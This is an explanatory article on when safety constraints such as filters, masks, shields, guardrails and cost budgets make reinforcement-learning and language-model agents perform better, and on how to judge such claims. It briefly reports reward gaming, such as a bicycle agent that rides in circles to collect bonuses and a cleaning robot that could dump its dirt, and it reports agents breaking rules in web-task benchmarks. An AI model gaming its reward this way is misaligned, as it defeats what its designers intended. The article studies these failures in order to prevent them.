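# When safety constraints improve an agent's task performance, and why

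## What does it mean for a safety constraint to improve performance?

A safety constraint is a limit that people place on what an AI agent may do, in order to prevent harm. In some experiments, such limits have improved the agent's performance, although engineers usually expect an agent with fewer options to do its job a little worse. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) taught a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight by trial and error, while software corrected any command that would take the drone outside its limits on position, speed and tilt. The software also picked safe starting points for the practice flights. This drone passed a fixed score with 2.5 times fewer interactions with the simulator than a drone that practised without the software and spent most of its practice outside the limits.

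Whether that means safety *improved performance* depends on what one compares the drone with, and on which score.

### Basic vocabulary

The drone is an *agent*, a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment (position, speed, tilt), and an *action* is what it does next, here setting the thrust of four rotors. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The drone's reward is 1 when it is on the planned path and falls towards 0 as it drifts away. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and the *return* is the total task reward the agent collects during it. The drone acts 50 times a second for five seconds, so a perfect return is 250.

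The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the drone, a program adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the return goes up. The *training budget* is how much practice the agent gets, usually counted in steps, where a step is one action and its result. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the average return of a policy $\pi$ as

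$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain total.

The same words fit an agent built on a language model. For an airline's chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far plus the booking database. An action is either a message or a *tool call*, meaning a structured request to another program, such as one that cancels a ticket. The return is often a single 1 or 0 at the end. Many studies of these agents involve no training: the policy is a finished model plus its instructions, so there is no learning for a constraint to speed up. (Papers on customer-service agents also use "policy" for the company's rulebook, which is a different thing.)

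### The forms a constraint can take

Any limit on an agent's states or actions counts as a safety constraint if it is meant to prevent harm, whether the limit is enforced, penalized when broken, or only stated. These forms differ considerably in how strictly they restrict the agent.

The standard mathematical form is a cost budget, known as a *constrained Markov decision process*. Alongside its reward, each action carries a cost $c$, for instance 1 whenever a warehouse robot bumps a shelf and 0 otherwise. The agent's problem is then

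$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the average total cost and $d$ is the budget. With $d = 2$ the robot may bump shelves twice per run on average. "On average" is the catch: a run with ten bumps is acceptable if enough other runs have none. That will not do for every hazard. A drone that must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude has to do so at every moment, and Kushwaha and colleagues treat such limits as a separate, stricter type.

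A *penalty* subtracts from the reward but forbids nothing. Learning algorithms often turn a budget into a penalty by training the agent on the altered reward $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost $c$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent stays under. Other researchers skip the budget and set $\lambda$ by hand. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava.

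An *action mask* hides dangerous actions before the agent chooses. For each move in the lava world, Pranger and Könighofer compute the risk, the probability that the agent ends up in the lava if it makes that move and then plays as safely as it can. The mask leaves only the moves whose risk is at or below a threshold, such as 0.01. If no move qualifies, the least risky ones stay available.

A *safety filter* lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Many papers call this a shield, though some also use that word for masks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built one for a water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. The tank's inflow switch must stay unchanged for three time steps after each change. If the agent proposes to shut off the inflow when the water is so low that the tank could run dry before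 the switch may change again, the shield keeps the inflow on. It has to look ahead because no permitted action helps by the time the tank is empty.

A *guardrail* similarly blocks or flags a language-model agent's tool calls, but it usually leaves the agent to find a substitute. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that can wrongly cancel a flight the customer has already flown, because the rule against it exists only in the assistant's instructions. A few lines of code in the cancellation tool can reject the call and return an error that names the broken rule. This error is *corrective feedback*, a message that tells a blocked agent what was wrong so that it can try again. Not every guardrail provides such feedback, and *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests the same guardrail with feedback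 and with a bare denial.

A *written rule* is the weakest of these in one respect, because nothing enforces it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, gives the sample rule "Never edit a file under `sources/`". The agent reads such rules from text files in a project. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) separates these instructions from built-in controls such as permission rules and sandbox settings. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, a rules file worked only as advice that each agent interpreted in its own way, while an enforced gate blocked every forbidden attempt.

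Finally, a *norm prior* is knowledge of what people find acceptable, built into an agent before it learns its task. A text-game agent might start with low scores for any command that most people would call theft, and so try robbing a shopkeeper last. The agent can still choose robbery, and could learn to do so if the reward were high enough.

### Compared with what?

Papers on constrained agents use at least three yardsticks. The *unconstrained baseline* is the same agent, trained and tested with no safety constraint. The *late-filter baseline* trains without a safety filter and then has to work with one in the test. A *rival safety method* is some other way of keeping the agent within the same limits, such as a penalty. Here are four drones with invented scores:

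| Drone | During training | During the test | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | No constraint | No filter | 100 |
| Filter-trained agent | Filter | Filter | 92 |
| Rival safety method | Penalty | Filter | 88 |
| Late-filter baseline | No constraint | Filter | 80 |

In this example, a paper could accurately report that the filter-trained agent beats the late-filter baseline by 15 percent, that it beats the rival by four points, or that safety reduces the return by 8 percent. The real scores in the drone study fall in the same order as these made-up ones.

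The three comparisons are useful to different people. The late-filter comparison shows an engineer who must fly with a filter, perhaps because a regulator insists, that the filter should also be on during training. That baseline is weak, though, because its policy was trained without the filter and may keep proposing commands that the filter overrides, which can cause a jerky back-and-forth that control engineers call chattering. The comparison with a rival matters to someone choosing between safety methods. Only the comparison with the unconstrained baseline tests whether having limits is better than having none, and in the table the constrained agent does worse. If a constrained agent does better on that comparison, the result needs explaining, because the unconstrained agent was free to use the same policy.

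### Which score went up?

Sometimes the constrained agent only learns faster. In the water tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues found that learners with and without the shield all reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones took much less time. Comparing the learners only at the end of training would miss this benefit.

A safety constraint can also raise the final score. In one grid world, where a robot shares the floor with a moving opponent, only one version of the agent found the best path. Its shield accepted a ranked list of three actions, and the agent was not penalized when the shield corrected it. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, a shield that enforced rules about when to surface did not change the score.

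When training stops after a fixed number of steps, an agent that learns slowly can look like one that would never perform well. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, compared filtered agents with a well-known cost-budget method on a task where a small simulated car drives to a goal. At 100,000 steps the cost-budget agent had a much lower return, but with further training it eventually matched the others.

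The reward an agent is trained on is a *proxy reward*, which may differ from what people want. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward can overlook details and so teach unsafe behaviour. Test scores can also differ from what people want. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, gave web-browsing agents office tasks with rules attached, such as asking before deleting a record. The agents completed 24.3 percent of tasks on average, but only 15.0 percent without breaking a rule. A guardrail on those agents could lower the first rate while raising the second, so whether it improved performance would depend on which rate was used to measure it.

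### Checks on a reported gain

Suppose a paper does report that a constrained agent beat an unconstrained one. Five things are worth checking before crediting the constraint.

1. **Equal information.** A filter has to contain knowledge about which actions are dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues note that methods with hard guarantees need a model of the system and cannot be used where there is none, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this need the main downside of their approach. The unconstrained learner typically has to discover the same facts by trial and error. So part of the gain may belong to the model and not to the limit. The way to find out would be to give the unconstrained agent the same model for some other use, such as planning ahead.

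2. **Equal data.** Oh and colleagues gave every agent the same number of steps on the task, but they had already learned the filter in a simulator before that count began. A subtler imbalance appears in the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues. When the shielded agent with the three-action list picks an unsafe action, it can update its estimates for up to four actions from a single step. An ordinary learner updates one.

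3. **Equal compute.** Checking every action takes time. In the simulated drone study a training step with the filter took about five times as long, so a policy that needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach the fixed score still needed roughly twice the clock time. That is a good trade on a real drone, where each step risks hardware, and a poor one in a cheap simulator.

4. **A success measure that does not already count violations as failures.** The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) gives credit only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the same scheme and notes that it ignores the path the agent took. A forbidden refund therefore counts as a failed task. If the right outcome was to change nothing, a guardrail that blocks the refund can turn that failure into a success with no help from the agent. The lava world has the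 same feature, because each fall costs as much as reaching the goal earns. So, less visibly, does the "unconstrained" baseline of Oh and colleagues, whose episodes end at the first violation and forfeit any later reward. It is reasonable to score violations as failures. But then "the safer agent performed better" partly repeats that it was safer.

5. **Enough runs.** On a 50-task airline benchmark, Hong and colleagues saw success rise from 36 to 48 percent with guardrails for one model (GPT-4o) and from 68 to 70 percent for another (GPT-5). The second gain is a single task. Neither was statistically significant ($p = 0.18$ and $p = 1.00$), and they warn that their tests may detect only large effects; a rise from 59 to 72 percent on a 100-task benchmark did pass. Repetition matters because these agents are partly random. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once per condition,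 with a simulated customer, and they note that two runs of the same task can drift apart before the guardrail has blocked anything. Reinforcement learning has the same trouble with the random seed that starts each training run, and five seeds per method, the number in both the drone study and that of Oh and colleagues, is not many when the gap between methods is small.

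## How can an agent do better with fewer choices?

The unconstrained baseline has an advantage that takes two lines to prove. Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the policies that respect the safety constraint. Every safe policy also belongs to $\Pi$, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

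The best safe policy performs as well as the best unrestricted policy when an optimal policy happens to be safe. A safety filter can't raise the best achievable performance, because the agent and its filter together amount to a rule for picking actions, and an agent without a filter could follow the same rule.

But the inequality compares the *best* policies, and agents often fail to find those. It also assumes a single agent, a fixed environment and reward, and the same observations with and without the constraint. So if a constrained agent does better, the gain must come from imperfect learning, added information, a flawed reward or the reactions of other agents.

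### Where a gain can come from

With a limited training budget, an agent usually ends up with a policy that falls short of the best one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, split this shortfall into two parts. They were studying how one stage of a language model's training can narrow its choices before reinforcement learning begins, but the split works for any agent. If $J^*$ is the best possible return and $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ the best return within the limits, then

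$$J^* - J(\pi) = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{pruning error}} + \underbrace{(J^*_{\text{safe}} - J(\pi))}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The pruning error is the performance that even a perfect learner would lose because of the limits. The learning error is the further performance an agent loses by learning imperfectly within them. An unconstrained agent has no pruning error, but its learning error may be larger because it has more to search through. The constrained agent does better if its limits reduce learning error by more than the pruning error they add.

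A constraint can also add information, such as which actions are dangerous. The subset argument fails if a filter reads a sensor that the agent lacks, because the agent alone could not follow the same rule. It also fails when a guardrail sends a language-model agent an error message, because the agent would never see that message without the guardrail.

Having fewer choices can help an agent when its reward is wrong. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every scoop of dirt could score highest by emptying its bin onto the floor and starting again. A ban on emptying the bin onto the floor lowers the highest score the robot can get but leaves the floor cleaner.

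Other agents may also react. A catch limit on one fishing boat reduces that boat's catch, but a limit on every boat lets the stock recover, so each boat may catch more over the years. The subset argument does not cover this case because the limit on every boat changes the environment each boat fishes in.

### A goal five moves away

Suppose an agent must make five correct moves in a row to reach a goal, which gives the only reward. At each step it has four actions, only one of which is correct, and a wrong move ends the episode. An agent that learns from reward alone has nothing to learn from until its first success, so assume it acts at random until then. It succeeds with probability $(1/4)^5$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. If a filter removes two of the wrong actions at each step, the probability rises to $(1/2)^5$, or once in 32 episodes.

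If $p$ is the chance of success in one episode, the chance of at least one success in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$. After 100 episodes, this is about 9 percent without the filter and 96 percent with it. If the experiment stopped there, nearly all the filtered agents would have reached the goal and most of the others would have learned nothing, although the same winning route was open to both.

Much of that gap comes from how badly the agent explores. Suppose instead that the agent remembers which moves ended an episode and never repeats them. Without the filter, it can make at most three wrong moves at each of the five steps, so it reaches the goal by episode 16. With the filter, it can make at most one wrong move per step, so it reaches the goal by episode 6. The filter then saves around ten episodes instead of a thousand.

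The filter must also keep the correct action at all five steps, or the agent will never succeed, however long it trains. A filter that removes the correct action at 2 percent of steps leaves a five-step route open with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90 percent. For a fifty-step route, the probability is about 36 percent.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) describes a way around this problem. In most methods, an action forbidden in a state stays forbidden there throughout training, so the agent may find only suboptimal policies. Chen's rules instead depend on how the agent reached the state. For example, a wheeled robot with a faulty motor might have to avoid two right turns in a row. It cannot turn right at a crossing if it has just turned right, but it can if it arrived by another path, so it can still try every action in every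 state at some point. Chen gives an exact test for whether such a rule lets the agent learn the best unconstrained policy, though the test requires a known environment with no randomness. Some rules fail the test. If the robot may turn right only after two moves up, it can never turn right in the bottom two rows of a grid.

Even a filter that never makes a mistake can eventually lower an agent's score. Suppose there are two five-move routes, a safe one worth 8 points and a dangerous one worth 10, and the filter blocks the dangerous one. Each agent plays at random until it finds the best route open to it, then always repeats that route. At episode 100, the filtered agent averages 7.7 points per episode and the unfiltered agent averages 0.9. The unfiltered agent's average overtakes the filtered agent's at around episode 1,650, and its running total does so at around episode 5,000. From then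 on, the filtered agent falls another 2 points behind with every episode, which is its pruning error.

### How learning time grows with the number of actions

Theorists often measure learning by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with always playing the best policy. In Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, the regret of a careful learner over $K$ episodes grows no faster than

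$$\sqrt{S A H^3 K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. No algorithm can beat this rate on the hardest problems. The number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the number of actions halves it. For policy iteration, a method that improves a policy in repeated rounds, Zhang and colleagues likewise obtain a limit on the number of rounds that grows in proportion to the number of actions left.

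These savings are modest, like those of the agent that remembers its mistakes, but simpler search methods can save more. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a bound of the form $T^2 A^k$, where $T$ is the length of an episode, $A$ is the number of actions, and $k$ is roughly how many moves ahead an agent must look to choose well. With $k = 5$, going from four actions to two divides the bound by 32, the same factor as for the random player. So a filter should help most when the task needs long sequences of correct moves and the learner explores poorly.

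An agent's regret also depends on when it learns which actions are allowed. Chen and Zhang's regret rate holds even if the allowed actions change between episodes, as long as the agent sees the whole list at the start of each one. They cite an earlier result showing that regret can grow exponentially with the number of actions if the agent sees the allowed actions in a state only when it reaches that state. Both results measure regret against the best policy allowed in each episode, so the pruning error must be added to it.

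How much is it worth to know the limits in advance? Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, put a number on this for masks that hide invalid actions, such as changes to a building's design that break an engineering requirement. An agent that knows the mask faces an ordinary learning problem. An agent that does not know it has to try actions to find out, and each invalid one ends the episode. On the hardest problems, any such learner loses at least

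$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

in reward over $T$ episodes, where $d$ is the number of independent unknowns that determine the mask. With 20-step episodes, at most 1 point per step and 41 unknowns, that comes to 200 points, or ten perfect episodes. This is the value of the information in the mask, and an unconstrained agent with the same information would save as much.

Reboul and colleagues also show that an agent can sometimes lose less reward while learning a mask by planning where to make its mistakes. In one example, the agent starts in front of many doors. One leads to the full reward, some lead to a corridor that gives almost as much, and the rest end the episode. At the far end of the corridor, the agent can test the same unknowns, and a mistake there loses only the last step's reward. A standard optimistic learner never uses the corridor, because any door it has not yet tried might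 give slightly more reward.

Bad actions can do damage beyond the episodes they waste. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain this with a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. A neural network represents the corridor and the staircase with many of the same internal features, so the probability of "descend" at the staircase falls too, before the agent has ever been there. Under their assumptions, after $T$ training steps it is at most

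$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the accumulated spillover from the corridor. A mask prevents this, because training never pushes down an action that the mask has hidden.

Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as invalid if it is impossible or catastrophic, such as walking into lava, and they assume that some valid action is always better. This assumption is reasonable for lava but does not hold for a dangerous shortcut that usually works, so their theorem does not show whether masking such a shortcut would help. Masking also means the network is not trained to tell valid actions from invalid ones. In their experiments, the performance of ordinary masked agents collapsed without the mask. Agents that had also learned to predict which actions were valid scored 43.2 with their own predictions and 43.9 with the true mask.

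In at least one setting, the constraint itself produces useful data. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system with state $x$ and control $u$ whose next state is

$$a x + b u + \text{noise},$$

where the agent does not know $a$ and $b$. Think of a heater that keeps a room near some temperature. A standard controller makes the heating proportional to how far the temperature is off, $u = -Kx$. The next state is then $(a - bK)x$ plus noise, so the data reveal $a - bK$ but cannot separate $a$ from $b$. A limit on the temperature forces the controller to break this proportion near the boundary, and those departures separate the two.

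When the limits bind often enough, the error in the estimates of $a$ and $b$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, faster than in the unconstrained problem. But regret over $T$ steps still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as without limits, and Schiffer and Janson measure it against a good *safe* controller. Their algorithm also needs a safe controller to start with. So the result explains how a constraint can speed up learning, but it gives no example of a constrained agent outperforming an unconstrained one.

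### Guidance without a limit

An agent can also use the knowledge behind a constraint without restricting its choices. *Reward shaping* adds a bonus $F$ to the reward during training to steer the agent towards good behaviour, but a careless bonus can change which behaviour is best. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and wins 100 at the goal. Suppose each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a bicycle that circles forever collects more than one that finishes. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which the agent did ride in circles around the start, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

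Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When these bonuses add up over an episode of $T$ steps, everything between the first and last states cancels:

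$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the condition that every final state has potential zero. This leaves just $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For the bicycle, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy look best.

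Safety knowledge fits this form easily. If states near a cliff have a low potential, the agent loses points when it approaches the edge and gets them back when it leaves. This should keep it away early in training, but if the best policy runs along the edge, a fully trained agent will still go there. This kind of shaping therefore has no pruning error, but it also gives no lasting protection. An ordinary safety penalty can permanently change the best policy because the agent never gets the lost points back.

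Researchers can also use a potential to separate the effect of a filter's knowledge from the effect of its limits. They can give an unconstrained agent the same knowledge in the form of a potential and see whether it learns just as fast. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based bonuses lead to the same learning updates as starting the agent with suitable estimates of how good each action is, so shaping works like a prior.

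The theorem of Ng and colleagues shows only that such a bonus does no lasting harm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not show that the bonus helps, and that proofs of a benefit cover only particular cases. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that certain bonuses reduce the data an agent needs when they are part of a method that seeks out novelty. Laud and DeJong argued in 2003 that shaping helps by shortening the wait between an action and an informative reward. In the five-move task, for example, if the potential rises with each correct move, the agent can learn at once whether a move was right, so it no longer has to find all five together by chance.

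### Planning with an inaccurate model

Fewer choices can help even an agent that doesn't explore. Some agents learn a model of their environment and then search for the policy that does best in the model. The more policies they search, the more likely it is that the top policy scored well because of an error in the model.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 policies to choose from. One has a true return of 7 and the rest have a true return of 5. The model estimates each return with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate among the 999 mediocre policies is typically about 8.2, so the agent picks the good policy only about one time in eight. If the list is cut to ten policies, including the good one, the highest estimate among the nine mediocre ones is typically about 6.5, and the agent picks the good policy about two times in three. Its average return rises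 from roughly 5.2 to 6.3.

Jiang and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2015, which *POMRL* (2022) restates. They limited the agent by giving it a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ than the one used to judge its performance, so that it planned less far ahead. Their *planning loss* is the return that the agent gives up by following the best policy for its model instead of the best one for the real environment. The bound on this loss has two parts. Planning less far ahead raises the first part, because the agent ignores distant rewards, but lowers the second, because fewer policies can then come out as best and the agent has fewer chances to pick one by mistake. More data shrinks the second part towards zero, so the best planning distance grows as the model improves. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

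*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments with three kinds of limit, which were planning less far ahead, adding random actions and allowing only simpler policies. All three gave a U-shaped trade-off, in which the chosen policy performed poorly when the agent searched too few policies or too many.

None of these limits concerned safety. A safety constraint can bring the same benefit if it happens to remove many poor policies and few good ones. It might help especially if it keeps the agent in familiar states, where its model is accurate. This is a guess, though the 2018 paper proposes allowing more complex plans where the model is more accurate. The benefit should fade as the agent gathers data.

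### When a strict constraint slows learning

So far, something outside the agent has mostly decided which choices to remove, but sometimes the agent has to learn for itself whether a policy is safe. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how many samples this takes when the agent can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. They express the constraint as a safety score that must average at least $b$, which is equivalent to keeping a cost within a budget.

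If the final policy may miss the requirement by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is the same as for an unconstrained problem. If the final policy must meet the requirement exactly, the number becomes

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

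The new term $\zeta$, known as the *Slater constant*, is the margin by which the safest possible policy exceeds the requirement. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than this second figure on the hardest problems, so the increase is not a weakness of their method.

The smaller the margin, the more reward an agent loses to estimation errors. Suppose a warehouse robot may bump shelves at most 5 times per run on average. Its fast policy earns 100 points with 6 bumps, and its safest policy earns nothing with 4 bumps, so the margin is 1. The best it can do is use each policy half the time, for 50 points and exactly 5 bumps. If it overestimates the bumps of both policies by 0.1, it will use the fast one only 45 percent of the time and lose 5 points. Now suppose the fast policy has 10 bumps and the safest has none, so the margin is 5. The best mixture is still half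 and half, but the robot loses only 1 point from the same error. With the smaller margin, it must estimate bumps five times as precisely to keep its loss equally small. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, that takes 25 times as many samples, which is where the $\zeta^2$ comes from.

The strict bound is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times the relaxed one, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy clears the requirement. The largest possible total safety score is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the margin as a fraction of that maximum. If the margin is a tenth of the maximum, the strict bound is 100 times the relaxed one. For several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin by the constraint that leaves the least room, so adding a constraint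 can only shrink the margin or leave it unchanged.

Recent work has found the same pattern without a simulator that answers any query. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study an agent that learns by acting in episodes of $H$ steps. They prove that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if small violations are acceptable, which matches the unconstrained rate. Their bound for a final policy with no violation is $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same $1/\zeta^2$ factor in its upper bound for tasks that never end.

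These results are consistent with the benefits of a ready-made mask. With a cost budget, the agent has to estimate the total risk of each policy, whereas a mask specifies which actions are available because its builder has already worked that out. Oh and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case of a perfect filter, an agent can learn within its limits as if its problem were unconstrained.

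## Do safety filters help robots and other control agents learn?

Real filters are never perfect, because they use approximate models of a machine. Engineers have tested them on drones, cars, pendulums and walking robots, mostly in simulation. Agents that train with a filter usually learn in fewer steps, and when tested with that filter, they do better than agents that trained without it. There is less evidence that they beat agents with no limits at all, and much of that evidence comes from tasks in which breaking a limit ends the episode or reduces the reward.

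### How a predictive safety filter works

The drone study used a *model predictive safety filter*. It contains a model of the drone, meaning equations that predict the next state from the current one and the four rotor thrusts, and a bound on how wrong a prediction can be. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that bound by starting a simulated drone in random states, sending it random commands and recording the largest error. During a flight, the filter repeats the same steps 50 times a second:

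1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter searches for a plan of 20 commands, covering the next 0.4 seconds, whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal.
3. The drone must stay within its limits throughout the plan, even if the model is slightly wrong. The filter therefore predicts a region of possible states for each step, and the whole region has to fit inside the limits.
4. The plan must end in a *terminal set*, a group of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.
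5. The drone carries out only the first command, and the process starts again.

In symbols, if the policy proposes $\pi(x)$ in state $x$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \lVert \pi(x) - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_i \subseteq X_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } i, \quad X_H \subseteq X_{\text{term}},$$

where $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ are the planned commands, $X_i$ is the region of possible states after $i$ steps and $H = 20$. If the proposal is safe, a plan can start with it and the filter changes nothing.

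The terminal set is needed because a drone can be within its limits but unable to avoid crossing them. A plan could otherwise end with the drone a centimetre from the boundary at full speed. Requiring each plan to end in the terminal set ensures that the drone always has a safe plan from the previous step to fall back on.

Other filters do without a long plan. A *barrier function* $h(s)$ is a number that is positive inside the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, allow only actions that satisfy

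$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

so the agent can use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining margin in one step. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall in metres and $\eta = 0.2$. A robot one metre away may move at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step and 16 in the one after, so it slows down as it approaches. The hard part is finding a suitable $h$. Distance alone won't do for a heavy robot that needs several steps to brake.

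Both of these filters make the smallest correction they can, which Krasowski and colleagues call *action projection*. In *action replacement*, the filter substitutes a safe action that may be quite different from the one the agent proposed.

### Three ways to train with a filter

The simplest way is to leave the filter on during practice, so that the drone carries out the corrected command. The learning algorithm needs a record of commands and their results, but it isn't obvious whether to record the proposed command or the corrected one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that learns from its own current behaviour. For algorithms of this kind, they record the proposed command with the result of the corrected one, as if the filter were part of the drone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends training the critic, the part of an agent that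 estimates how good each action is, on the command that the machine carried out. Otherwise the critic attributes the corrected command's result to the proposed command.

If training records the action the agent proposed, and the filter always turns full thrust towards a boundary into a gentle stop, the agent has no reason to avoid asking for full thrust.

A penalty on corrections gives it one. During training, the reward becomes

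$$r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{corrected}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a correction costs. An ordinary safety penalty applies only after the drone has crossed a limit. This one applies as soon as the policy proposes an unsafe command, and it grows with the size of the correction.

The third change is to start practice flights in safe states. A drone can start within its altitude limits and still be falling too fast to recover. So the training program draws a random starting state and runs the filter's search from it. If the search finds no safe plan, the program draws another state.

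### The drone experiments

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones with every combination of these changes. Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training, and penalizing corrections made the flights smoother. Safe starts greatly sped up learning and raised the final return. The drones with all three changes scored highest.

Safe starts helped a lot, but choosing better starting states doesn't limit what the agent may do. The test flights also began in states that the filter had approved, so drones with safe starts had practised on the kind of start they would face, while the others had practised partly on hopeless ones.

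Drones with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than drones with none of the changes. Their lead was smaller at a fixed return of 200, where the saving was the 2.5-fold figure mentioned earlier. That threshold is demanding for the unmodified drones, whose return averaged only 200.2 at the end of training. Some baselines received a penalty $\beta$ for each step outside the limits. Compared with the fastest of these, the fastest filter-trained drone reached 80 percent of its final return seven times faster and needed 1.8 times fewer interactions to pass 200.

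The final scores are averages over five training runs and 100 starting states. "Filter-trained" here means all three changes together:

| Agent | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without filter | $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Trained without filter | $\beta = 0.01$ | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Trained without filter | $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
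| Trained without filter | $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter-trained | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter-trained | $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter-trained | $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter-trained | $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best filter-trained agent scored 214, and the late-filter baselines scored 199 to 210. It beat the plain baseline by 7 percent and the best penalized one by 2 percent. Each score has a standard deviation of around 14 points, which includes differences between starting states as well as training runs, so the order of the top few agents is uncertain.

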